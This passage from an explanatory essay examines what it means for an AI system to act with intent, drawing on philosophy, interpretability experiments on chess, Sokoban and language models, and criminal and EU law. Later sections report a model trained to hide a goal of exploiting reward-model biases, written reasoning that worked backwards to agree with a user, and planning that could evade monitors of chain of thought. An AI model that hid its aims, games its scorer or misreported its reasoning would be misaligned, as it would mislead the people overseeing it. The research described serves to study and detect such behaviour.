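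Commitment can make a difference to behaviour. The committed robot goes right if it has already chosen the parcel in cell 5, but goes left if it is only now choosing. A table whose rows record only the present situation can't copy this behaviour. Its maker could add a column for the chosen parcel and let the robot update it, so that the table would carry the choice from one moment to the next.

This extended table might satisfy Cohen and Levesque's definition. According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of sequences of beliefs and goals over time, which leaves open how a system produces those sequences. If an observer may ascribe beliefs and goals to the table, it can have intentions under this definition. Bratman's theory is stricter because it requires an intention to feed into reasoning about means. An investigator would have to find both a stored plan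 and a process that consults the plan to work out the remaining steps, and the extended table has no such process.

However, Bratman's theory applies less directly to the intention with which someone acts. Suppose a woman enters two competitions whose rules allow her to win only one. Bratman thinks that she can't rationally intend to win both, since she knows it is impossible. Yet she practises for each with the intention of winning it. He concludes that "with the intention" is ambiguous, and that here it refers only to a desire that guides what she does. If a guiding desire is enough, the robot doesn't need a settled plan to step to the right with the intention of collecting the parcel. Hugh McCann objected that this view adds more states that are nearly intentions and separates forms of intention that a theory ought to unite.

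### Reasoning from one state to another

A definition might instead require that the system reach the action by reasoning. On a natural account, a system reasons when it moves from one state to another because of what the states represent. The planner seems to do this when it goes from "cell 4 is worth 9" to "a step right from cell 3 is worth 8".

The full table may do it as well. It goes from a representation of where the robot and the parcel are to a command, and it issues a different command if the parcel is somewhere else. To exclude the table, one has to require an intermediate state that represents what an action would lead to. The planner's 8 is such a state, and nothing in the table is. (Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's demand that thoughts develop from earlier thoughts is similar but requires much more.)

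Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, holds that a direct causal link between thoughts isn't enough for inference. He imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive doesn't infer the second thought from the first. The philosopher Shea uses the same case to argue that inference requires more than thoughts following one another because of their content.

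Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition as this ingredient, under which a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. For example, she might know that it rained last night and that rain makes the streets wet, and conclude that the streets are wet because she takes those two facts to support that conclusion.

By this condition the planner doesn't reason either. It subtracts 1 from 9 because it is programmed to, and no part of it takes the 9 to support the 8. Boghossian is writing only about conscious, voluntary reasoning by people that leads to beliefs. He sets aside reasoning about what to do, so applying his condition to a robot goes beyond what he claims.

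It is also hard to say what an investigator should look for. One possibility is a belief about how the premises bear on the conclusion. Philip Pettit holds that robots can't reason because they can't ask themselves whether one proposition follows from another. Boghossian thinks this requirement would exclude children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. The boy appears to be reasoning, although he may have no concept of a proposition.

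Taking might instead consist in following a rule, but this seems to lead to a regress. To follow the rule "answer every email at once", a person has to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it, which is an inference. A behaviourist could avoid the regress by saying that following a rule is just being disposed to act as it requires. Boghossian rejects this because people's rules are supposed to explain their dispositions, and a disposition can't explain itself.

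In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies denies that inference requires taking. He argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference. If he is right, the condition is no reason to deny that the planner reasons. Anyone who claims that the planner reasons would still have to explain how its subtraction differs from the depressive's train of thought.

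### Looking for goals with a classifier

These definitions are only useful if investigators can tell what goes on inside a system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to recognise goal-directed systems. They start from a definition in terms of policies. Imagine two ways of producing a policy. One picks an action at random for every state. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second source is more likely to produce it than the first:

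G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that π came from the second source, if both sources were equally likely beforehand. A classifier can estimate p, and an estimate of 0.8 gives a goal-directedness of 4. In another version, both sources use random rewards, but one gives significant reward in only a few states. Xu and Rivera expect such sparse rewards to favour policies that look many steps ahead.

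This definition is behavioural, so the planner and the full table get the same score. Xu and Rivera hope that a classifier will detect the internal features that accompany high scores.

One experiment used a simple game with 500 states and 6 actions, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The researchers trained 50 tables of action values with sparse rewards and 50 with rewards in every state, and classifiers learned to tell the resulting policies apart. The researchers then tested the classifiers on policies from new tables trained on the game's normal rewards, and on policies from a tree search that used these new tables to judge where its moves would lead. They had expected the classifiers to rate the search as more goal-directed than the new tables, but the classifiers gave it about the same score, with less confidence.

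In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy from the new tables so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings hardly changed. The classifiers seemed to respond mainly to how often a policy left the taxi where it was.

In the third set of experiments, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from a single random token in each text. A classifier then learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy from their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text.

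Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated copies that learned from one token as the most likely to have had sparse training, followed by those that learned from ten tokens and then those that learned from all of them. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70 per cent for the dense case. The classifier also labelled a copy trained by a different method, which gives one signal per text, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

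The classifier does seem to detect something real about these copies, but its training labels record how each copy was trained, and nobody checked whether any of the copies had a goal or compared possible answers. A copy that learns from one token receives far less correction from each text, so its activations may differ because training changed it less. The taxi analogy is also loose, because a rare reward at the end of a long route favours looking ahead, whereas predicting one random token requires no more foresight than predicting them all. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may be detecting peculiarities of the training method, and they didn't test it on other types of model. Their results therefore don't resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about probing for goals.

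### Between searching and storing

Even with a perfect view of the inside, it may be unclear whether a system searches. The corridor's first table of sums had a column for the value of each action, and the robot's maker threw those columns away. If she had kept some of the results, she would have built something between the planner and the full table:

| Robot | What it stores | What it does in cell 3, with the parcel in cell 5 | Stops in cell 1 once a step costs more than |
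|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the rules of the corridor | works out every total | 2.5 points |
| List of cell values | how much each cell is worth | subtracts the cost of a step from 9 and from 7, then compares | 7 points |
| List of action values | how much each action is worth | compares 8 with 6 and 0 | never |
| Full table | the best action | retrieves "right" | never |

The last column assumes that every robot receives the new step cost. The planner calculates that four steps at more than 2.5 points each would cost more than the parcel is worth. The robot with the list of cell values applies the new cost only to its next step, because its stored value of 7 for cell 2 is still based on later steps costing 1 point each. The other two robots cannot use the new cost.

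A planner can also fill in its own table by saving each answer and reusing it when the same situation comes up. It searches the first time it encounters each situation, and once it has encountered all 50, it only retrieves saved answers. If intent requires search, the robot gradually loses its intent as it gains experience, although its behaviour in the corridor never changes.

Hubinger and colleagues treat the division of labour between training and running as a matter of degree. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. If training can supply P bits in total, the system has to cope with N different environments, and it costs training f(x) bits to build a system that does x bits of search itself, then the optimisation applied in each environment is

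(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search uses up 10 of them. With 5 environments, a system that does no searching gets 200 bits of preparation for each. Adding a bit of search removes 2 bits of preparation per environment, so searching leaves the system worse off. With 50 environments, preparation alone provides only 20 bits for each, while putting all of P into search provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They also expect training that penalises slow systems to favour answers worked out in advance, and training that penalises long programs to favour search.

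A mechanist can accept all this and say that intent comes in degrees too, depending on how much of the comparison happens when the robot decides. The robot with the list of cell values would then have less intent than the planner and more than the full table. Or she can define intent by what the system is able to do. The experienced planner still has a program that would start searching again if the cost of a step changed, and the full table doesn't. Intent would then depend on a program that may never run again. A behaviourist will reply that if the program does run, the two robots behave differently, and if no change could ever make it run, it is hard to see why it matters.

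Search programs often use stored answers too. The tree search in the taxi experiment did, and chess programs use endgame tablebases. A mechanist can accept this, because what matters is how the program uses the entry it retrieves. A woman who looks up train times is still planning her journey if she compares the trains. The list of action values is a harder case. The robot that uses it compares 8 with 6, but the list contains neither the parcel's 10 points nor the penalty for each step, so the robot probably fails the requirement that the system represent its objective.

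### One circuit, two descriptions

A different objection is that what a piece of hardware computes depends on how someone describes it. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and its output is at high voltage only when both inputs are. The circuit computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does. A suitable choice of labels might therefore turn the full table into a planner.

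Mechanists reply that labels must remain correct when someone intervenes on the circuit. The planner's values pass this test because changing one changes the values calculated from it. The table's rows don't affect one another, so no labels could turn them into values of this kind. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout a planner is harmless because the circuit still compares the same options.

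A system meets a definition that requires search if it compares outcomes at any one level of description. The objector can also point out, correctly, that the planner, described in enough detail, is a processor that looks up one instruction after another. But the planner compares outcomes at another level of description, so it still meets the definition, whereas the full table compares no outcomes at any level.

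### Practised action

A strict condition may exclude much of what people do, such as braking at a red light or following a memorised escape route. Spontaneous acts are also a problem for Bratman's theory. Someone who suddenly waves to a friend hasn't planned it, yet Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to the wave, and the person waving can answer it. Bratman has allowed that there may be intentional action without intention. This preserves his theory of plans, but the theory then no longer explains all intentional action.

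Boghossian answers that practice can hide a process without removing it. Someone can know the way to work so well that she drives it without a second thought, and he says that automating an inference doesn't mean it wasn't one to begin with. This is plausible if the driver still runs through the steps too quickly to notice, but less plausible if practice has replaced the steps with a stored response, as in the planner that saves its answers.

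A mechanistic definition works better if its condition applies to the whole system rather than to each act. A tennis player has no time to compare ways of returning a fast serve, but she has chosen to play, and she can change her tactics or walk off the court. Her trained response serves an intention because a process that meets the condition keeps it in use. Similarly, a robot could have the full table for its steps and a planner that decides each morning whether parcels are worth collecting and, if they are, switches the table on. Its steps would then count as intentional even though it retrieves every one from the table.

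But the original full table also went into use because of a planner, the one whose answers somebody copied. So the mechanist has to explain why a planner inside the robot gives the robot's steps an intention when one in the maker's office does not. She can say that the planner inside still controls whether the table is used. If the cost of a step went up overnight, it would leave the table switched off in the morning, whereas the planner in the office had produced all its answers before the robot first moved. On this account, a planner in the office that controlled the robot by radio would also give the robot's steps an intention.

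## What experiments find inside trained networks

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes out the steps the network follows, so they could resemble the corridor's planner, its three-line rule or its full table. Anyone applying a mechanistic definition has to find out which by experiment.

### A network that copies a chess engine

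The nearest real case to the thought experiment comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, so it corresponds to the planner in the thought experiment. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on its 15.3 billion estimates. During play, a short program has the network rate every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, with no search outside the network.

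The largest network reached an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had for the training data. Against other programs, the network's rating was 2299 and Stockfish's was 2713. The network is therefore an imperfect copy of Stockfish, and the two can be distinguished even under a behavioural definition.

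Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Even if the network solved all of those, it must have solved at least 95.3 per cent of the positions that were new to it. A literal table can't return an answer for a position it doesn't contain, so the network must compute something that carries over from one position to another.

The network need not be searching, as the corridor's three-line rule shows. It may have learned many rules of thumb and a way to combine them. One such rule might be that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins material. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that training distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into the network. But they measured only the network's outputs, which show that it approximates the algorithm's results but not how it computes them.

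One of their comparisons gives weak evidence of a process with several steps. They varied the number of layers, the stages through which a network passes its input, while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2 layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles and those with 4 solved 41 per cent, while those with 8 or 16 solved about 80 per cent. Search would need several stages in sequence, but so would elaborate rules of thumb, and networks with 32 layers did no better than those with 8.

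The short program outside the network does compare options, about 30 in a typical position, much as the robot with a list of action values does. It keeps no record of earlier choices. When several moves all seem certain to win, the network may give each of them its highest rating, and the program sometimes fails to win because it keeps switching between ways of winning. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose moves in such positions. On Bratman's theory, this system would have no intention to win in a particular way, however well it rates single moves.

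### Look-ahead in another chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead inside a chess network. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with search, and removed the search. The network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so, like the lookup table, it copied a planner's answers.

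In one of Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this testable. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the third move would land reduced the correct move's odds, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They compared this with the effect of other squares, leaving out the altered square and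 the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares typically lowered 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

The researchers also found a single number that controls how much information passes from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting it to zero lowered the network's probability for the correct first move by enough to turn 50 per cent into 18 per cent or less. They also trained a classifier to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a classifier trained on the activations of an untrained copy of the network.

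These results apply to selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They followed only the best line of play in each and didn't test whether the network compares it with others, so if search is defined as requiring several candidate lines, they found look-ahead but not search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative sequences of moves, although this varies greatly from one position to another.

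### What changing an internal state can show

The corridor's planner and full table have the same policy, but they respond differently to internal changes. If somebody held the planner's value for cell 4 at 0 while the parcel was in cell 5, its robot would stop in cell 3. The full table has no such value to change. Experiments that change internal values can therefore support claims about how a system produces its outputs that a list of those outputs can't.

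Experiments that alter a network's activations don't settle what those activations represent. Warming a thermostat's sensor changes what the thermostat does, but the sensor's reading represents only the room's current temperature. In a chess network, the activations for the square h4 might matter because they represent the rook's future move, or because they represent an existing weakness near the black king. A network could learn that such weaknesses are important without representing any sequence of moves.

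Jenner and colleagues have some evidence against the second reading. Some parts of the network pass information between squares that a particular kind of piece, such as a knight, bishop or rook, could travel between. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's destination, but only in the parts for the piece that would land there. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the correct move's odds fell by at least as much as they would if its probability dropped from 50 to 18 per cent. Blocking the parts for other pieces made little difference. One would expect these results if the network were working out what the rook could do from h4. That explanation is still an interpretation, supported by the number of different predictions it gets right.

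### Correct moves that the network discards

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't establish that the look-ahead determined its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would pick if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the network's final choice was different. Of these puzzles, 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead.

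Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these failures and again found that the network looked ahead, computing the right continuation but not playing it. Their classifiers predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Cutting the same connection between the third and first moves again made the correct move much less likely in over a tenth of cases.

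The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they changed the activations at one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than stop the network from overriding answers it already had.

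These positions are a problem for a mechanistic definition that requires only that a system contain a search. The network does something like a search, but a different process picks the move, so a mechanist has to require that the search produced this particular action. The behaviourist has a problem too, because "it wants to win" predicts the sacrifice and the network plays the quiet move. "It wants to win without taking risks" does predict the quiet move, but a separate output of the same network, which estimates who will win, showed a better chance of winning with the sacrifice in 97 per cent of cases.

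### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The network was not given a model of the game. The researchers count a system as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

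The researchers trained simple classifiers to read two things from the activations for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the player was made to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, whereas the corridor's full table would return the same entry however long its robot waited.

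To find out whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

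| Layer changed | Player's route: learned patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the learned patterns did better in every comparison. The patterns' apparent meanings also predicted which way the player would go. However, the researchers added the "never" pattern again at every step, so some of the effect may come from constant pressure to avoid certain squares. In their examples, though, the routes they read from the network did change to the long way round.

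The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which a route appears, proves unworkable and is replaced by another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce this, and it is much closer to the corridor's planner than to a lookup table. In the Sokoban network that the paper partly reverse-engineers, connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

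Bush and colleagues changed how the network got the boxes onto the targets, but the network still got them there. Their experiments don't show that the network contains a goal that someone could find and replace. It also remains open how widely the findings apply, though the researchers report similar evidence from a second type of network and a second game.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, can represent possible rhymes before it starts writing a line. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Using a substitute model that breaks activations down into interpretable parts called features, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Because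 a language model produces text one token at a time, it could instead have improvised the line until the last word and then picked one that rhymed.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". Adding a feature for "green" at the line break made the line end in "green", but adding it anywhere else had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The model therefore had at least two candidates and wrote towards one of them. The experiments give less evidence about whether it chose between them by comparing the lines they would lead to.

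Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

Research from 2026 suggests that rhyme planning depends heavily on the model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans a word only if an internal representation causes it both to produce that word later and to choose suitable words leading up to it. They argue that being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning, because someone could also predict the later outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though that model wouldn't be planning them.

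Researchers tested whether models in the Qwen-3 family plan ahead, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and did worse when the researchers switched off its "accountant" features. But when the models completed couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. They often identified the rhyme early without writing towards a particular word.

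Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Claude, adding features changed the rhyme at only one position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the rhyme word was due. When he added the features at the line break and let a model write the whole line, 703 of 720 lines began with the added word and the rhyme didn't change. Copying all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he copied nothing. This test doesn't depend on finding the right features, so it is his best evidence that these models keep no usable plan at the line break. He treats the result as limiting the earlier finding rather than refuting it, since his models are far smaller than Claude.

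Models of similar size can differ as well. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the line break after the first line of a couplet. It doesn't respond to the break after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, and steering Llama there doesn't change its rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between a place where an investigator can read the coming rhyme and a place where changing the activations changes the rhyme. Only the second is evidence that the model uses the information there.

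### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write a chain of thought, a text that works towards an answer, before they give the answer. People can read this text, and the model also takes it as input when it produces each later token. The text can therefore carry a plan from one token to the next, like the extra column that let a table keep to its chosen parcel. An investigator can intervene on it by changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes.

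A chain of thought may also state what the model is trying to do, which is the nearest thing in an AI system to the avowal that answers Anscombe's "Why?", but the statement may not match the computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when asked how it got there, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the model, they found one path that estimated the total as near 92 and another that used "lookup table" features to get from a 6 and a 9 to a final digit of 5. The model had memorised sums of single digits, like the grid in Levesque's pamphlet, but it didn't follow the procedure it described.

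That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but it can also mislead. In another experiment, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, which means the model had worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to find. When they suppressed the features involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

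The written steps did lead to the final answer, but they were wrong about where the 0.8 came from. The researchers could also show this without looking inside the model, because whenever they changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought ended at the new number. When the problem used the square root of 64 instead, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. So a purely behavioural test can expose some misleading reasoning, if the investigator guesses what to vary.

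These are a few chosen examples from one older model. They show that a model's written reasoning can be wrong about what drives its answer, but not how often this happens in newer models. The process behind them may not be unusual, however. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2026 research in which language models' middle layers contained a correct answer and later layers replaced it, apparently to agree with the user.

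How much an investigator can learn from a chain of thought also depends on how much planning the model can do without one. If the small Qwen models seldom plan even one line of verse ahead internally, they probably have to write down any long plan they follow. Hanna and Ameisen found that unwritten planning increased with model size, and warn that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning.

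### A goal the model was trained to hide

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included invented research about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to exploit others that appeared only in the invented research, such as a supposed bias towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This was behavioural evidence of a general aim, since nobody had trained it to write those verses.

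The internal evidence was consistent with this. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short prompts when the researchers formatted them as conversations with an assistant, but in only 1 of the 100 without that formatting. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

Marks and colleagues had also directly trained the model to put chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features that respond to recipes in general contributed most to this answer, which looks like a trained habit, close to a row in a lookup table. The features for the biases contributed much less, but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the answer changed to vegetables. Since the habit and the hidden aim both contributed, a mechanistic definition has to specify how large the aim's contribution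 must be before the model counts as recommending chocolate in order to please its scorer.

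## Which definition suits prediction, blame and law

Someone who asks whether a model recommended chocolate in order to get a higher score may want to predict its next recommendation, or to decide who is legally liable for harm the recommendation caused. These purposes require different facts about the model, so one definition of intent may not suit both.

### Prediction

A behavioural definition is enough to predict the robot in the corridor as long as the full table has a column for whatever might change. Looking inside the robot helps when a column is missing. For example, if the table has no column for the step penalty, an owner who has inspected it knows that the robot will ignore an increase in the penalty, while someone who knows only the robot's goal would expect the robot to respond.

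A behaviourist can accept this, as Adam Shimi did, by treating facts about the mechanism as evidence of what a system will do. For prediction, it makes little difference whether the definition of intent also includes those facts.

### Aims and side effects in criminal law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) collects the legal meanings of intent, mainly from England and the United States, and adapts them to software. A person has direct intent when she aims at a result, even if she doesn't enjoy it or think it likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still directly intends to kill. People also directly intend the means to their ends. In 1960 an English court found that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official.

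Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows to be virtually certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows the explosion will kill them, and in England that can be enough for murder. The deaths have to be virtually certain only on the assumption that his plan succeeds, so he can't excuse himself by saying the bomb was unreliable.

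The formal test in "The Reasons that Agents Act" doesn't count side effects as intended. By that test, Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage. In law, he obliquely intended to destroy it if he knew the fire was virtually certain to reach it. The test suits someone who wants to know why Bob lit the fire, whereas the law often holds people responsible for side effects they knowingly cause.

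Courts have to infer intent from conduct. In one English murder trial, the judge told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and see his intent. They had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. The conduct is only evidence of a state of mind, so this approach is not a behavioural definition, though it resembles one. English law briefly held that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, then returned to the question of what the accused himself foresaw.

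Software allows the inspection that the judge ruled out. A jury that watched the robot in the corridor might infer that it foresaw getting the parcel. An expert who inspected its software could confirm this if she found the planner, but if she found the full table, she would have to correct the jury, because the table contains no forecasts.

### Ashton's requirements

Ashton lists ten requirements for a system to be capable of intending anything. Some concern its surroundings. For example, the state of the world must be measurable, and there must be an agreed notion of cause. Others concern the system itself, which must choose actions, have plans and aims, and use its own causal model to predict the results of its actions.

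The full table does surprisingly well on plans. Ashton counts any sequence of actions as a plan if it is predictable before the first action, and allows it to depend on circumstances. The 50 rows fit that description. But the table has no causal model with which to predict anything, and this also matters for Ashton's definition of direct intent, which has four conditions:

| Condition for directly intending to collect the parcel | Planner | Full table |
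|---|---|---|
| Other actions were available | yes | yes, though each row contains only one |
| The system can observe or infer the result | yes | yes, "parcel in hand" is a column |
| By the system's own estimate, its action can cause the result | yes | it makes no estimate |
| The system aims at the result, or by its own estimate another action was less likely to cause it | yes | it has no explicit aim and makes no estimate |

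The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls implicit aim, lets a court infer a person's aim from their choice. Someone who fires a gun at another person's head, knowing it is loaded, can hardly deny aiming at harm, because he could have done something less harmful.

However, this condition is too easy to meet. The bomber could have left his bomb at home, which would have made the passengers' deaths less likely. By this condition, he therefore directly intended their deaths, and a separate category of oblique intent is unnecessary. Even a careful driver could have stayed at home, so she directly intends any accident she foresees as possible. Ashton recognises part of the problem, noting that a car built to minimise every bad outcome might never leave the garage.

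Requiring foresight has the opposite fault. The planner's program contains nothing about floors, so it doesn't foresee that the robot's wheels will scuff them and cannot obliquely intend the damage, however certain the damage is. The full table is an extreme case, since it foresees nothing. A company could exploit this requirement by leaving a harmful side effect out of its system's model, although courts have sometimes treated people who deliberately avoid finding out as though they knew, and might treat the company the same way.

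Some conduct is an offence only because of the intent behind it. Traders cancel orders all the time, but a trader who places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead the market, is spoofing. If a court ruled that a lookup table cannot intend anything, a firm could use one to spoof without liability unless the court considered the intentions of the people behind it.

A court in Singapore took that approach to software in 2020. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had cancelled trades that the firm B2C2's program had made at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer had set that price nine months earlier for use if the market appeared empty, and a fault at Quoine had made it appear empty. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known of a mistake. The court reasoned that because the program always gave the same output for the same input, it should consider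 what the programmer had known when writing it. It rejected Quoine's argument because Quoine couldn't show that the programmer had known that only a mistaken trader would accept the price.

The corridor's planner and full table each always give the same output for the same input. By this reasoning, a court would treat them alike because it would look to the person who made them rather than to their behaviour or computation.

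### "Objective" or "effect"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reduces the need to prove intent. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

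Because "effect" is an alternative to "objective", a regulator who shows that a recommender distorts its viewers' decisions in this way doesn't also have to prove that anyone aimed at the distortion. A full lookup table would therefore be no harder to ban than a planner. The Act's preamble adds that the company providing or using the system need not have intended significant harm.

But the word "purposefully" remains, and it describes the technique. It helps exclude accidents, such as a website that makes a viewer anxious by listing its videos alphabetically. A table copied from a recommender that had learned to make people anxious is harder to classify. If the purpose must be a person's, the company can say nobody there had it. If a system's purpose is enough, the regulator still needs a definition of a system's purpose, and the one Carroll and colleagues wrote for manipulation would cover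 the table.

### The garrison that always defends

Deception seems to depend on what the deceiver believes and intends, so it is a hard case for behavioural definitions. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. They define both belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. For intention, they use a version of the test in which the outcome is guaranteed.

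One can picture their main example as a garrison facing an enemy. The garrison is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. The enemy sees which it does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak garrison. The garrison gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

Suppose the garrison always defends and the enemy attacks only garrisons that retreat. A weak garrison then gets 2 points by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, so it defends as a strong one would. The enemy acts as though the garrison were strong. When the garrison is weak, this belief is false, and Ward and colleagues count the case as deception.

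Suppose the commander of a second weak garrison relies on a faulty report that it is strong. This garrison also defends, and the enemy draws the same false conclusion. The two garrisons behave identically, but the first deceives and the second makes a mistake. Both would defend against this enemy whatever they knew about their strength, so neither counts as believing that it is strong, and that part of the definition does not distinguish them.

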